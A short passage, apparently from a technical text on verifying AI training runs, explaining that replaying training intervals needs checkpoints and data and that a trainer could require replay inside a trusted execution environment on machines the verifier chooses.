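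Replaying also requires giving the verifier the checkpoints and training data for the chosen intervals. A trainer who wants to keep them secret could insist that the replay run inside a TEE. The verifier would then depend on a chip maker again, but it could choose the machines and make sure the trainer never had access to them.
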